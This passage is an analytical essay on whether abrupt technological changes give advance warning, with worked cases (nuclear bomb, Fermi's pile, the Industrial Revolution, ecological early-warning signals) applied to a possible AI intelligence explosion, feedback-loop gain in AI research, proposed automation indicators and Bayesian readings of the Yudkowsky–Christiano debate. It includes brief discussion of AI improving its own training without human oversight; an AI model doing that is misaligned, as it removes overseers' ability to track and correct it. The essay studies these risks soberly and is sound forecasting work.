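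Superconductors gave much less warning. The record temperature for superconductivity had not risen since 1973, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin, so an observer before 1986 would have expected no jump. From 1983 the physicists Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller tried oxides instead of the usual metal alloys, and in 1986 they found one that superconducted at 35 kelvin. This was a small advance on the record, but it showed that the supposed limit was wrong and that a class of materials was worth testing. Researchers who understood the result had about a year's notice that further advances might follow.

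Explosives had improved even more slowly. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* rates each explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. Gunpowder scored about 0.5. More than 1,100 years later, the best chemical explosive scored about 1.85. The atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 scored 4,500.

Physicists could predict the jump to nuclear weapons from nuclear physics, though not from any chart of past explosives. They discovered in December 1938 that uranium nuclei can split, and they could calculate how much energy each split releases. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, estimated that five kilograms of the right kind of uranium could explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite. They badly underestimated how much uranium a bomb needs, but they were right that it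 would be thousands of times more powerful than any existing explosive. Their memorandum was secret, so only a few scientists and officials knew about it.

The atomic bomb was not clearly a cheaper source of explosive power than TNT. In 2014 dollars, building one more bomb of the 1946 design cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,400. Including development costs raises the bomb's figure to $111,000 per ton. These estimates are rough, and the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb. Still, they matter for the argument about AI, because theories of gradual progress predict smooth gains in value for money much more strongly than smooth gains in power per kilogram.

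### The first nuclear reactor

The reactor that Yudkowsky cites is a separate case from the bomb. Enrico Fermi's team built it in late 1942 in a squash court at the University of Chicago, from layers of graphite blocks, many of which held lumps of uranium. A uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits, and graphite slows them, which makes them more likely to split other nuclei. Some neutrons escape through the surface, but a larger reactor loses a smaller share of them. Each new layer therefore raised k, the average number of neutrons in one generation per neutron in the previous generation.

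A few uranium nuclei split spontaneously all the time, so the pile always had a small supply of new neutrons. As long as k is below one, each of these starts a chain that dies out. Counting the neutron that starts it, the average chain contains

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons. The neutron count thus rises long before the reaction can sustain itself.

| k | Neutrons per chain | Reciprocal |
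|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |

The count climbs more and more steeply, which makes it hard to extrapolate, but its reciprocal falls to zero exactly where k reaches one. In an invented example, the reciprocal is 0.20 at layer 40 and 0.10 at layer 48. A straight line through the two points reaches zero at layer 56, so the builders would know the threshold eight layers in advance.

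Fermi's team took neutron counts as they added layers to the pile. Fermi corrected the counts for the pile's size so that they fell on a nearly straight line, and from that line the team expected the pile to pass the critical size at about the 56th or 57th layer. Cadmium rods, which absorb neutrons, kept the pile safe as it grew. The crew finished the 57th layer on the night of 1 December and stopped.

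The next day they pulled the last rod out a little at a time. After each pull, the count rose and then levelled off. In the middle of the afternoon, after one more pull, it kept growing, doubling about every two minutes. Fermi let the power reach about half a watt and then had the rods put back.

At that point k was about 1.0006. The doubling was slow because less than 1% of the neutrons emerge seconds or more after a nucleus splits, and the reaction can't grow without them when k is this close to the threshold of one. This gave people time to react, but if k had been a few per cent above one, the reaction would have grown far too fast for anyone to control.

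The neutron counter tracked the approach to criticality throughout construction, while a meter for useful power would have shown nothing. But to predict the critical size, the team needed three things that a passerby lacked: a theory that identified k as the quantity that mattered, an instrument that responded to it, and a way of increasing it in small steps.

### What the reactor implies for AI

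In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky used an almost-critical nuclear pile as an example of a precursor with very little impact. He made a similar point with AlphaGo, which by his account added only a little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go. A chart of the technical ingredients would have looked smooth despite the jump in playing strength.

Christiano answers that nuclear technology is an exception. He argues that many people work on a goal when it is obviously valuable, and that in fields with a lot of spending, most progress is gradual on most measures. He sees excellent reasons why nuclear weapons broke this pattern but has not heard comparable ones for AI. When a commenter suggested that a small group might reach advanced AI through an idea nobody else was pursuing, Christiano replied that the same argument would apply to solar panels or rockets, so the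 record of past technology should show many such surprises.

Grace lists four unusual features of nuclear weapons that might explain the jump. They used a newly discovered physical phenomenon. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, probably far more than earlier research on explosives. By the time people realised that such weapons were possible, it was already worth trying to build them on a huge scale. Their mechanism also involves a threshold. AI clearly lacks some of these features, since researchers have pursued it for decades and companies have increased their spending over many years.

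*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) argues that the threshold for a chain reaction explains little of the jump in explosive power, since chemical explosives also work by chain reaction. Nuclear weapons are thousands of times more powerful because splitting a nucleus releases far more energy than a chemical reaction does, and no energy source lies in between. Even if the weapons had improved gradually from the discovery of fission to 1945, each of those years would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI of this gap between energy sources.

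Christiano's answer is a strong reply to anyone who expects AI to repeat the jump of 1945, but a weaker one to the comparison with the reactor, which needs only a feedback loop whose strength passes one. AI research might have such a loop, whose gain would correspond to k, and it could pass one even in a crowded, well-funded field. But the comparison also weakens Yudkowsky's case. Physicists could predict the pile's behaviour several layers ahead, the first crossing produced half a watt, and the reaction grew slowly because k was barely above one. How abrupt AI progress would be also depends on how far the loop gain rises above one and how long each cycle takes, and the reactor provides no evidence about either.

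### The Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution, the largest economic change on record, isn't among AI Impacts' ten events. No single metric jumped, but the pattern of growth changed. For most of history, income per person rose and fell without a lasting upward trend. From about the early nineteenth century, it kept growing, first in Britain and then elsewhere.

The economist Oded Galor's unified growth theory tries to explain the long stagnation of incomes and the escape from it with one set of mechanisms. In a farming society, better technology lets the same land feed more people, so the population grows until income per person is back near its old level. Suppose that output per person equals technology multiplied by the square root of land per person. A 10% improvement in technology then raises income per person by 10% at first, but the gain disappears once the population has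 grown by 21%. Someone who watched only wages would therefore conclude that technology was standing still, even though population growth showed it advancing.

In Galor's account, a larger population produces more new ideas, so technology improves faster. Eventually it changes so quickly that education becomes worthwhile, and parents choose to have fewer children and invest more in each. Population growth then stops absorbing the gains, and income per person starts rising quickly. Technological change speeds up throughout, but for most of that time it barely affects income per person.

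Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott describe a different mechanism in *Malthus to Solow* (2002). Their economy has two ways of producing the same goods. Farming needs land, which is in fixed supply, while industry needs only labour and capital. Industrial methods improve at a constant rate from the beginning, but nobody uses them until they pay, which happens when

A > (r/θ)^θ × (w/(1 − θ))^(1 − θ)

Here A is the productivity of industrial methods, r is the cost of capital, w is the wage and θ is capital's share of costs. The right-hand side stays roughly flat while income stagnates. If A starts at a tenth of the required level and grows by 1% a year, it takes about 231 years to reach that level, and until then its growth has no effect on output or wages. After that, the economy moves out of farming, land stops limiting growth, and living standards rise steadily.

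Both are threshold models, but economists built them to fit a change that had already happened and chose parameter values that produce it at about the right time. The models show that a long build-up without rising incomes is possible, which is a much weaker result than predicting when the change would happen.

Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson looked for the build-up in *When Did Growth Begin?*, a study of English productivity from 1250 to 1870. Wages alone are a misleading measure of productivity in this period. After the Black Death, for example, pay rose because workers were scarce, even though they were no better at producing things. After allowing for such swings in population, they found no productivity growth before about 1600. Growth began then, almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, and stayed modest until it sped up in the early nineteenth century.

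England's productivity therefore grew smoothly for around two centuries before growth accelerated. Nobody alive at the time could have measured this trend, because separating it from the effects of plague took a statistical model and several centuries of records. Even a perfect measurement in 1700 would have shown slow, steady growth, with no sign of the later acceleration. The finding also fits poorly with accounts in which technology accumulates over thousands of years, because productivity in England seems to have been flat for at least the 350 years before 1600.

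### Who could have seen the change coming?

| Case | Metric that gave no warning | Possible source of warning | Who could have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic telegraph | Speed of ships | Telegraphs on land, public attempts to lay a cable | Any observer |
| Transatlantic flight | Speed of ships | Range and speed of planes | Any observer |
| Intercontinental missile | Speed of planes | Range and speed of rockets | Mostly insiders |
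| Nuclear weapons | Power of chemical explosives | Energy released by fission | Insiders, from 1939 |
| Chicago reactor | Useful power | Neutron counts | Insiders |
| YBCO | Temperature record | The 1986 discovery | Nobody before 1986, then specialists |
| Industrial Revolution | Income per person | Productivity growth from about 1600 | Nobody at the time |

In every case, anyone who only extrapolated the obvious metric would have missed the change. A smooth trend is therefore poor evidence that no abrupt change is coming if the metric doesn't measure what might change. In five of the seven cases, another quantity gave useful warning well in advance, but only the Chicago team could use it to locate the threshold precisely. The others knew at best what was likely to happen and roughly how large it would be.

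We can't infer the odds for AI from the five-out-of-seven result. All seven are famous cases that ended in dramatic change, and the right indicator is much easier to pick afterwards. A fair test would also count the times when an indicator suggested a great change that never came.

British Royal Navy warships had been growing in size at an increasing rate since the seventeenth century, along a curve that Grace describes as close to hyperbolic and that reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of its time instead of 400. Anyone who trusted the curve in 1858 would have expected far larger ships within about ten years, but by many measures nobody built a bigger ship for about forty. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds, lost money for years and ended up laying telegraph cables.

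## Could early-warning signals reveal an approaching threshold?

Aircraft range and neutron counts gave useful warning because somebody understood why they mattered. A warning sign that didn't require this understanding would be far more useful for AI, where people disagree about what to measure. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for one, and their best candidate is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point.

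If a marble sits in a bowl that gradually gets shallower, its resting position stays about the same and so gives no warning. But the marble takes longer to roll back each time something nudges it.

The simplest model in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) has a stable state and a boundary beyond which the system runs away instead of returning. After a small disturbance, the system recovers at a speed proportional to the distance between the stable state and the boundary. As conditions change, the two move closer together and recovery slows, until they meet at the tipping point and recovery stops. In many models, recovery starts to slow long before the tipping point.

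### From slow recovery to growing fluctuations

Researchers can seldom nudge a whole ecosystem and time its recovery, but weather and chance disturb it constantly. Let x be the system's distance from its resting state, and let a be the share of any disturbance that remains one time step later:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

Over a long period the variance of x, which measures the size of its fluctuations, settles at a level V. Each step shrinks the old variance to a²V and adds the variance of the noise, so V = a²V + noise variance. Solving for V gives

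V = noise variance / (1 − a²)

| a | Steps to lose half of a disturbance | Variance, compared with the noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 times |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 times |

The fluctuations therefore grow without limit as a approaches one. The number a is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between each value of x and the one before, so the record increasingly resembles its own recent past. It helps to check for both signs. If every disturbance became twice as large, the variance would quadruple while a stayed the same, and no tipping point need be near. (The neutron count in the Chicago reactor follows nearly the same equation, with k in place of a.)

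Laboratory experiments with lasers and nerve cells have confirmed the slowing. Scheffer and colleagues cite evidence from outside the laboratory that autocorrelation rose before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, and that the variance of brain activity rose minutes before an epileptic seizure. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes a rare experiment on a whole lake. Researchers added top predators over three years to destabilise its food web and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing, but after it had begun to reorganise.

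### How often the warning fails

A system can also tip without any warning. Scheffer and colleagues give the example of a rare, extreme event that pushes it over the boundary while it is still far from the tipping point. Conditions can also change so fast that there is no gradual approach to detect. False alarms arise by chance, or because an unrelated trend makes the data look more variable. Even when an alarm is correct, we can't use it to predict exactly when the system will tip, because random disturbances often tip a system early. We also can't tell how large the change will be, since slowing can precede milder thresholds too.

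Some abrupt changes may not suit this method. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* points out that critical slowing down in physics classically belongs to continuous phase transitions. Boiling at ordinary pressure is not a continuous transition, so the pan of water on the stove is a poor candidate.

In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) question the historical evidence for early-warning signals. Researchers often choose a record because it ended in an abrupt change, but some of those systems may have changed by chance without being near a tipping point. Several chance disturbances in the same direction push a system steadily away from its resting state, which can look like rising variance and autocorrelation. Choosing records that ended in collapse therefore favours records that seem to contain a warning. In *prosecutors fallacy*,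 an entry in his online research notebook, Boettiger (2012) suggests that this could have happened with the ancient climate records.

The method also often misses real tipping points. In a later entry, Boettiger describes work by Perretti and Munch in which this happens at the noise levels ecologists commonly observe. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) reports error rates that are "quite severe" for common indicators, even under favourable assumptions. An indicator based on an explicit model of the system did better.

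No single error rate applies everywhere, because *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions* finds that an indicator usually works well for some systems and badly for others. But a simple calculation shows how much the error rate depends on the amount of data. An estimate of a from n readings has a standard error of about √((1 − a²)/n). Suppose researchers compare an early stretch of data with a later one, and set the alarm to go off 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The table gives the chance that the alarm detects a real rise in a.

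| Readings in each stretch | a rises from 0.5 to 0.7 | a rises from 0.5 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16% | 41% |
| 50 | 30% | 80% |
| 100 | 50% | 98% |
| 200 | 77% | Almost 100% |

These figures are optimistic because they are calculated for perfect measurements with no underlying trend, and because the formula overestimates the test's performance on the shortest series. Someone who applied the test to ten unrelated metrics would also have a 40% chance of getting at least one false alarm.

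Collecting more data takes time, and the system may tip before there is enough. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* compares these timescales for the system of currents that carries warm water north. When the data are analyzed in 50-year windows, a rise in variance becomes detectable only when the currents are already well on the way to collapse. At that point, detecting a rise in autocorrelation would take about 75 years of data. Even closer to the collapse, a random fluctuation would on average tip the currents in less time than it takes to collect the data.

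### Do AI measurements suit the method?

Researchers who study sleep have much better data. *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic* uses five-minute windows of 100 readings each. Fithian's analysis of METR's time horizons covered only 26 AI systems, released over several years. Splitting them into two stretches of 13 would give even worse odds than those in the top row of the table.

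AI measures also have a strong trend, which must be removed before studying the fluctuations around it. If progress speeds up and researchers subtract a straight line, the remaining values are too high at both ends and too low in the middle. Neighbouring values then resemble each other, so autocorrelation looks high even if there are no random disturbances. Subtracting a more flexible curve avoids this but can also remove real fluctuations. Scheffer and colleagues warn that results depend on such choices.

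The measuring instrument changes too. A revision as large as METR's 55% increase in its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon could easily hide the fluctuations that the method relies on. Ordinary measurement error makes successive readings less alike, which conceals a rise in autocorrelation.

Financial markets resemble AI development more than lakes do, because people run them and react to what they learn. Scheffer and colleagues note that traders who discover a pattern profit from it until it disappears, and that some crashes follow unusually calm periods. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* reports that rising variability could still signal danger in the system as a whole. In the equation above, larger shocks would raise variability without slowing recovery. Rising variability in AI progress could likewise mean only that laboratories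 were releasing bigger, less frequent updates.

The method also needs a resting state to which the system returns. The compounding formula pⁿ has no such state, because the share of finished jobs rises with reliability and nothing pulls either back. A new algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects would be closer to a sudden change in conditions, which the method can't detect in advance.

### Would a feedback loop slow down before the threshold?

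Self-sustaining acceleration is a better candidate, because below the threshold research growth does tend towards a settled pace. In the feedback equation based on the work of Cunningham and colleagues, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g, follows

d(ln g)/dt = h − b(1 − G)g

Here G is the loop gain and h is the push from growing staff and compute (called a in the earlier version). At the settled pace, the braking term b(1 − G)g balances h. If a lucky discovery raises g by 1%, the braking term grows by 1% too, so g falls back at a rate of 0.01h. A small disturbance therefore shrinks at rate h, whatever the loop gain is. With h at about 1.1, as in the earlier example, two thirds of a disturbance disappears within a year, whether the loop gain is 0.5 or 0.99.

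So the usual warning sign is missing as long as progress keeps up with its settled pace. In the tipping points that Scheffer and colleagues describe, a stable state meets a boundary. Here the settled pace instead rises towards infinity as G approaches one, and the system never reaches it.

Real progress would lag behind its settled pace, so recovery from shocks would still slow somewhat. The exact recovery rate is b(1 − G)g, which equals h only at the settled pace and falls to zero as G reaches one. The next table shows what happens as the loop gain rises linearly to one over five years. It assumes that h is 1.1, that progress starts at its settled pace, and that random shocks change g by the same typical percentage throughout.

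| Years before the crossing | Pace of progress, compared with the start | Recovery rate per year | Variance of ln g, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.7 times | 0.76 | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 2.6 times | 0.58 | 1.6 times |
| 0 | 5.5 times | 0 | 2.5 times |

The variance reaches only 2.5 times its original level, because the slowing comes too late for larger fluctuations to build up. Even this increase would be hard to measure. A typical disturbance lasts about a year, so a year of data contains little more than one independent reading, however often researchers take measurements. The pace rises earlier than the variance, and by more.

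If the climb took one year instead of five, the variance would rise 1.8-fold by the crossing, slightly more than the 1.6-fold rise in the pace, but nobody could measure it in time. A loop like this could therefore cross a real threshold without any detectable increase in fluctuations, so calm data wouldn't show that the threshold was far away.

### Measuring the driver instead

The alternative is to track the quantities that drive the process, as the progress measures for grokking do in a small network. Several researchers have suggested which quantities to track in AI.

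Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests for whether AI is going through a regime change.

| Test | Sign of a regime change | Who could check it today |
|---|---|---|
| Forecastability | Simple scaling models abruptly fail in many fields | Anyone, for released models |
| Self-improvement loop | AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight | Mainly the laboratories |
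| Governance | Harm grows faster than oversight | Outsiders in part, from disclosed incidents |
| Resources | Synthetic data and abundant compute remove the present limits | Outsiders for total chip supply, laboratories for how they use it |
| Absorption by society | Change outruns labour markets, schools and law within months | Anyone |

Makrehchi gives no numerical cut-offs, so two people could apply the same test to the same data and disagree about the result. The timing is a bigger problem, because forecasts would keep succeeding until the threshold and fail only once the change had begun. The effects on schools and courts would come later still.

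The self-improvement test comes closest to tracking what would drive an abrupt change, but it measures human oversight rather than the strength of the feedback. AI could improve its own training unsupervised while the loop gain stayed below one, and progress could accelerate dramatically while people still approved every step.

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed two kinds of indicator for detecting the onset of an intelligence explosion. The first measures the extent of automation, such as the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce, and the second measures the pace of progress, such as improvements in algorithmic efficiency. They want companies to report these in a standard form to governments and independent auditors. They write that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI used inside a company's own research or don't specify which indicators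 to report. Chan and colleagues don't set a level at which either indicator should trigger an alarm, and they concede that an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed list, with 14 metrics for AI research. Several bear on the bottleneck argument. Time-tracking software could record which research tasks still occupy people. Controlled trials could compare teams of people, AI systems alone, and people working with AI. If the AI systems did as well alone as with human partners, people would no longer be adding anything on those tasks. A list of what AI may do without human approval would show which decisions a company had handed over.

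Other metrics are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A falling number of researchers would suggest automation, but a growing company might hire more people even while AI took over most of the work. Compute's share of research spending would rise if AI replaced staff, but also if the company paid for larger training runs. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend using the metrics together. They also warn that benchmark scores may show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is.

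### One number the laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues ask for data that would help estimate the loop gain itself. The most informative data may be the share of research spending used to run AI systems as researchers.

The reasoning starts from a company that divides its budget to get as much research as possible for its money. An extra dollar then adds the same amount of research wherever the company spends it, so if AI labour takes 10% of the budget, 1% more AI labour adds about 0.1% to research effort. Multiplying this budget share by γ gives the effect of better AI, where γ measures how well one more point on the ECI substitutes for having more AI workers. Existing estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, so one point is worth about as much as having 16% to 35% more AI workers.

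With their other values, a return to research of 1 and a response of capability to efficiency of 6.5, the loop gain is

G = 6.5 × γ × (AI labour's share of research spending)

They don't work out what this implies for the threshold, but the arithmetic is short.

| AI labour's share of spending | Loop gain if γ = 0.15 | Loop gain if γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.29 | 0.59 |
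| 51% | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 1.95 |

At the higher value of γ, the loop would reach the threshold when AI labour took about half of the research budget. At the lower value, it would fall just short even if AI labour took the entire budget. Cunningham and colleagues think AI labour's share is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. If so, this method gives a much lower loop gain than the 0.6 they derive from Anthropic's staff survey. The gap may exist because staff overestimated how much AI helps them. The value of γ may also be out of date, since it combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. Or companies might be spending too little on AI labour, in which case their budgets would understate its value.

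Nobody outside the laboratories can tell how close the feedback loop is to the threshold. OpenAI has said that coding AI's share of its research compute grew a hundredfold in six months, but not what the share was. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would leave the loop almost unchanged, while a rise from 0.5% to 50% might bring it close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what laboratories spend on AI labour for research.

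For several other quantities, outsiders have part of the picture:

| Quantity | What outsiders have | What only laboratories can see |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Estimates that grow uncertain for models since 2024 | Training compute of recent models, results from unreleased ones |
| Extent of automation | Totals that companies choose to publish | Individual tasks and how staff spend their time |
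| Research staff | Estimates of total headcount | Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority |
| Use of research compute | An estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of it on experiments in 2024 | What the experiments were for, and the amount spent on AI labour |

Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. But those totals could hide a threshold if one laboratory were far ahead of the rest. The frequency of reporting also matters. METR's review of Anthropic took nearly three months from start to publication, about half as long as a six-month climb in the loop gain would take.

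## How much does ordinary-looking data count for or against a threshold?

Suppose AI improves along its usual trend for another year. One person concludes that no threshold is coming. Another replies that the year before a threshold would look just like this. To judge between them, we need to compare how probable such a year was under each view.

Bayes' rule then gives the size of the change in belief. It is easiest to use with odds:

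odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data if the threshold account is true, divided by their probability if its rival is true.

Suppose somebody gives a threshold account a 30% chance and gradual progress 70%, so the odds are 3 to 7, and then sees a year of ordinary-looking data. If such a year had a 95% chance under both accounts, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the threshold account stays at 30%. If it had a 40% chance under the threshold account and a 90% chance under gradual progress, the ratio is 0.44 and the threshold account falls to 16%.

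The second pair of figures also determines how much an extraordinary year would support the threshold account. Such a year had a 60% chance under that account and only 10% under its rival, so observing one would multiply the odds in favor of the threshold account by six and raise its probability to 72%. Surprising data can make an account more probable only if ordinary data would make it less probable.

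In the first case, the probability of gradual progress stays at 70%, so a gradualist can't count an ordinary year as a success if the other side expected it too. Christiano applied this principle to Yudkowsky in Yudkowsky and Christiano, saying that if their views led to the same forecasts, Yudkowsky shouldn't claim credit for his own view's predictions or blame the opposing view for bad ones.

Ordinary-looking data counts against a threshold view that makes no forecast for the period before the threshold. Christiano took Yudkowsky to be saying that almost anything could happen to the value of AI coding tools, and replied that someone who believes this should be surprised each time the boring thing happens. Suppose a gradualist gives steady growth a 60% chance, while someone with no idea spreads their belief evenly over five outcomes, giving steady growth 20%. If we started with 70% confidence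 in the gradualist's view and 30% in the other, seeing steady growth would lower that 30% to 12.5%. Believers in a threshold avoid this loss only if they also forecast the ordinary trend until the threshold.

### Applying the ratio to each mechanism

A year of steady progress in language models is about as likely if Byrnes is right about a new kind of algorithm as if he is wrong, so it is little evidence for or against his account. A sudden improvement in language models would also be little evidence either way.

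A strengthening feedback loop is easier to test, because a loop that strengthens over several years should produce visible acceleration. Suppose a believer puts 60% on a climb lasting years, in which an ordinary year would have only a 10% chance, and 40% on a climb lasting months, in which it would have an 85% chance. The overall chance of an ordinary year is then 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 85% = 40%, the figure used in the worked case.

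| Account | Before | After an ordinary year |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop that strengthens over years | 18% | 2% |
| Feedback loop that strengthens over months | 12% | 14% |
| Gradual progress | 70% | 84% |

After a quiet year, the slow version of the feedback loop has almost no probability left, and the quick version is slightly more likely than before. Someone who believed in a slow climb can reasonably switch to a quick one. But they should also be much less confident that the feedback loop exists, since its total probability has fallen from 30% to 16%.

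The bottleneck account predicts that automation will spread while research speeds up only modestly. Many gradualists expect the same, so seeing this pattern is little evidence for either view. In a strict bottleneck, coding and other work must be done in fixed proportions, which limits how much faster coding can raise the output of code, as Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, points out. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per engineer would fit a strict bottleneck only if work other than coding had previously taken an eighth of engineers' time or less, or if much of the new code was for ideas that came to nothing. The figure therefore counts against a strict bottleneck, but not against one that people can partly work around.

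### Quiet years and dated forecasts

A threshold model that predicts a crossing within a certain period becomes less probable with each year that passes without one, even if it predicts nothing unusual before the threshold. Suppose that if there is a threshold, AI will cross it within the next ten years, with each year equally likely. After five years without a crossing, half of the probability initially assigned to the model has been ruled out.

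A threshold account without a deadline loses probability more slowly as ordinary-looking data accumulates. A comment on Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* compares the wait to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one. The expected number of further rolls is still 20, however long the wait has been. In the right half of the table, a threshold, if there is one, has the same 5% chance of being reached each year.

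| Quiet years so far | Ten-year deadline: probability of the account | Ten-year deadline: chance of crossing next year | No deadline: probability of the account | No deadline: chance of crossing next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3.0% | 30% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 23% | 3.3% | 27% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 18% | 3.5% | 25% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 8% | 3.9% | 22% | 1.1% |

If the account sets a deadline for the crossing, years of ordinary-looking data remove most of its probability. But the chance of a crossing in the coming year rises slightly, because the remaining probability is spread over fewer years. After eight such years, a critic could correctly say that the account had done badly and still be wrong to worry less about a crossing in the ninth. Its proponents could not restore the lost probability by choosing a later deadline.

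### Risky predictions and severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that people could find facts that agreed with almost any theory. In his view, a successful prediction supports a theory only if it was risky, meaning that without the theory we would have expected something else. His best-known example is Einstein's prediction that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight by a certain amount. Astronomers checked this during the eclipse of 1919 and could have found that Einstein was wrong. In Bayesian terms, a risky prediction that comes true has a likelihood ratio well above one.

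Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics and a critic of Bayesian methods, judges evidence for a claim by how severely the claim was tested. A claim passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and the test would very probably have shown it to be false if it were. By this standard, a smooth chart is weak evidence for gradual progress if it would have looked smooth even if progress were not gradual. METR's earlier task suite, for example, had too few very long tasks to severely test the claim that Mythos Preview had made no great leap.

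### The fire-alarm argument

A claim may be true and important even if nobody can test it severely until very late. In 1939, nobody could have used a chart of chemical explosives to test whether a bomb thousands of times as powerful was possible. Yudkowsky argues in his essay that general AI will be similar, and that people who wait for a clear sign will wait too long.

Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which smoke filled a room where groups of three students were answering questionnaires. Five of the eight groups did nothing, while students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks the groups stayed put because nobody wanted to look foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it makes leaving socially acceptable. He expects no such signal for general AI, because any sign will be open to dispute.

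Yudkowsky also doubts that experts can sense when a breakthrough is near. In 1901, two years before he and his brother flew, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky acknowledges that others said "decades" and were right, but he argues that experts who can't see how to do something feel much the same whether it is fifty years away or two. That feeling is therefore weak evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio close to one.

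Even a striking success is hard to interpret. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess needed less general intelligence than some had thought. Yudkowsky says that if we had a thousand Earths, we could count how often a victory at Go came ten years before general AI, but we have only one, so nobody knows.

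This is a good argument for preparing early. To use an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start thinking about it today. A small chance of a disaster that could kill everyone also justifies a great deal of work.

Ordinary-looking data doesn't justify a higher probability of a threshold, however. If every year before an abrupt change looks the same, an ordinary year isn't a warning that the change is coming. The initial 30% must come from other evidence, such as an understanding of the mechanism. Physicists in 1940 had that understanding for the atomic bomb, but nobody has it for general agency.

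The argument is also no reason to avoid making forecasts. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He concluded that most confident claims that general AI is far away aren't based on any model of future progress.

It seems fair to ask believers in a threshold which ordinary outcome they are confident won't happen. In 2021, Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether he would be surprised if AI was a pretty big deal in ten years but there was still no general AI. Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised.

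### Smoothness found in hindsight

In the same debate, Yudkowsky guaranteed that after any fast takeoff, somebody could look back and find earlier systems that seemed to lead up to it. He said that some step in the process is always continuous on some level. I think he is right, so smoothness that people find afterwards is nearly worthless as evidence.

Suppose there are 20 metrics for the years around a real jump, and each has a 15% chance of looking smooth. If they are independent, the chance that at least one looks smooth is 96%. Without a jump, that chance is practically 100%, so finding a smooth metric is almost no evidence either way. But suppose everyone had agreed in advance on one metric, which had a 90% chance of looking smooth without a jump. A smooth result would then be six times as probable without a jump as with one, and would lower a 30% probability of a jump to about 7%.

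Looking for jumps in hindsight has the same problem. If each of the 20 metrics has a 10% chance of appearing to jump by accident, at least one will do so 88% of the time.

Christiano avoided this mistake when the debate turned to Go. He proposed measuring progress by how fast playing strength rose with time or research spending, and guessed the result would fit his view. He added that he already knew roughly what had happened, so he shouldn't get much credit for being right.

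A metric chosen in advance also needs a clear rule for what counts toward it. Christiano predicted that AI would at some point make people and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. Yudkowsky asked whether an AI that helped design a chip, and so halved the time needed to write a research paper, would count. Christiano answered that he meant the output of the whole field, including its real bottlenecks. He accepted that he would be wrong if human gatekeepers prevented that doubling from ever happening.

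Yudkowsky made a weaker commitment, saying that it wouldn't greatly contradict his view if the decisive technology brought no big jump on existing tasks but did much better on tasks that few people were watching. This may be true, but it means that no metric people choose today could count strongly against him. A useful forecast needs a metric, a time to check it and a result that would count as a failure.

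### The change of slope in 2024

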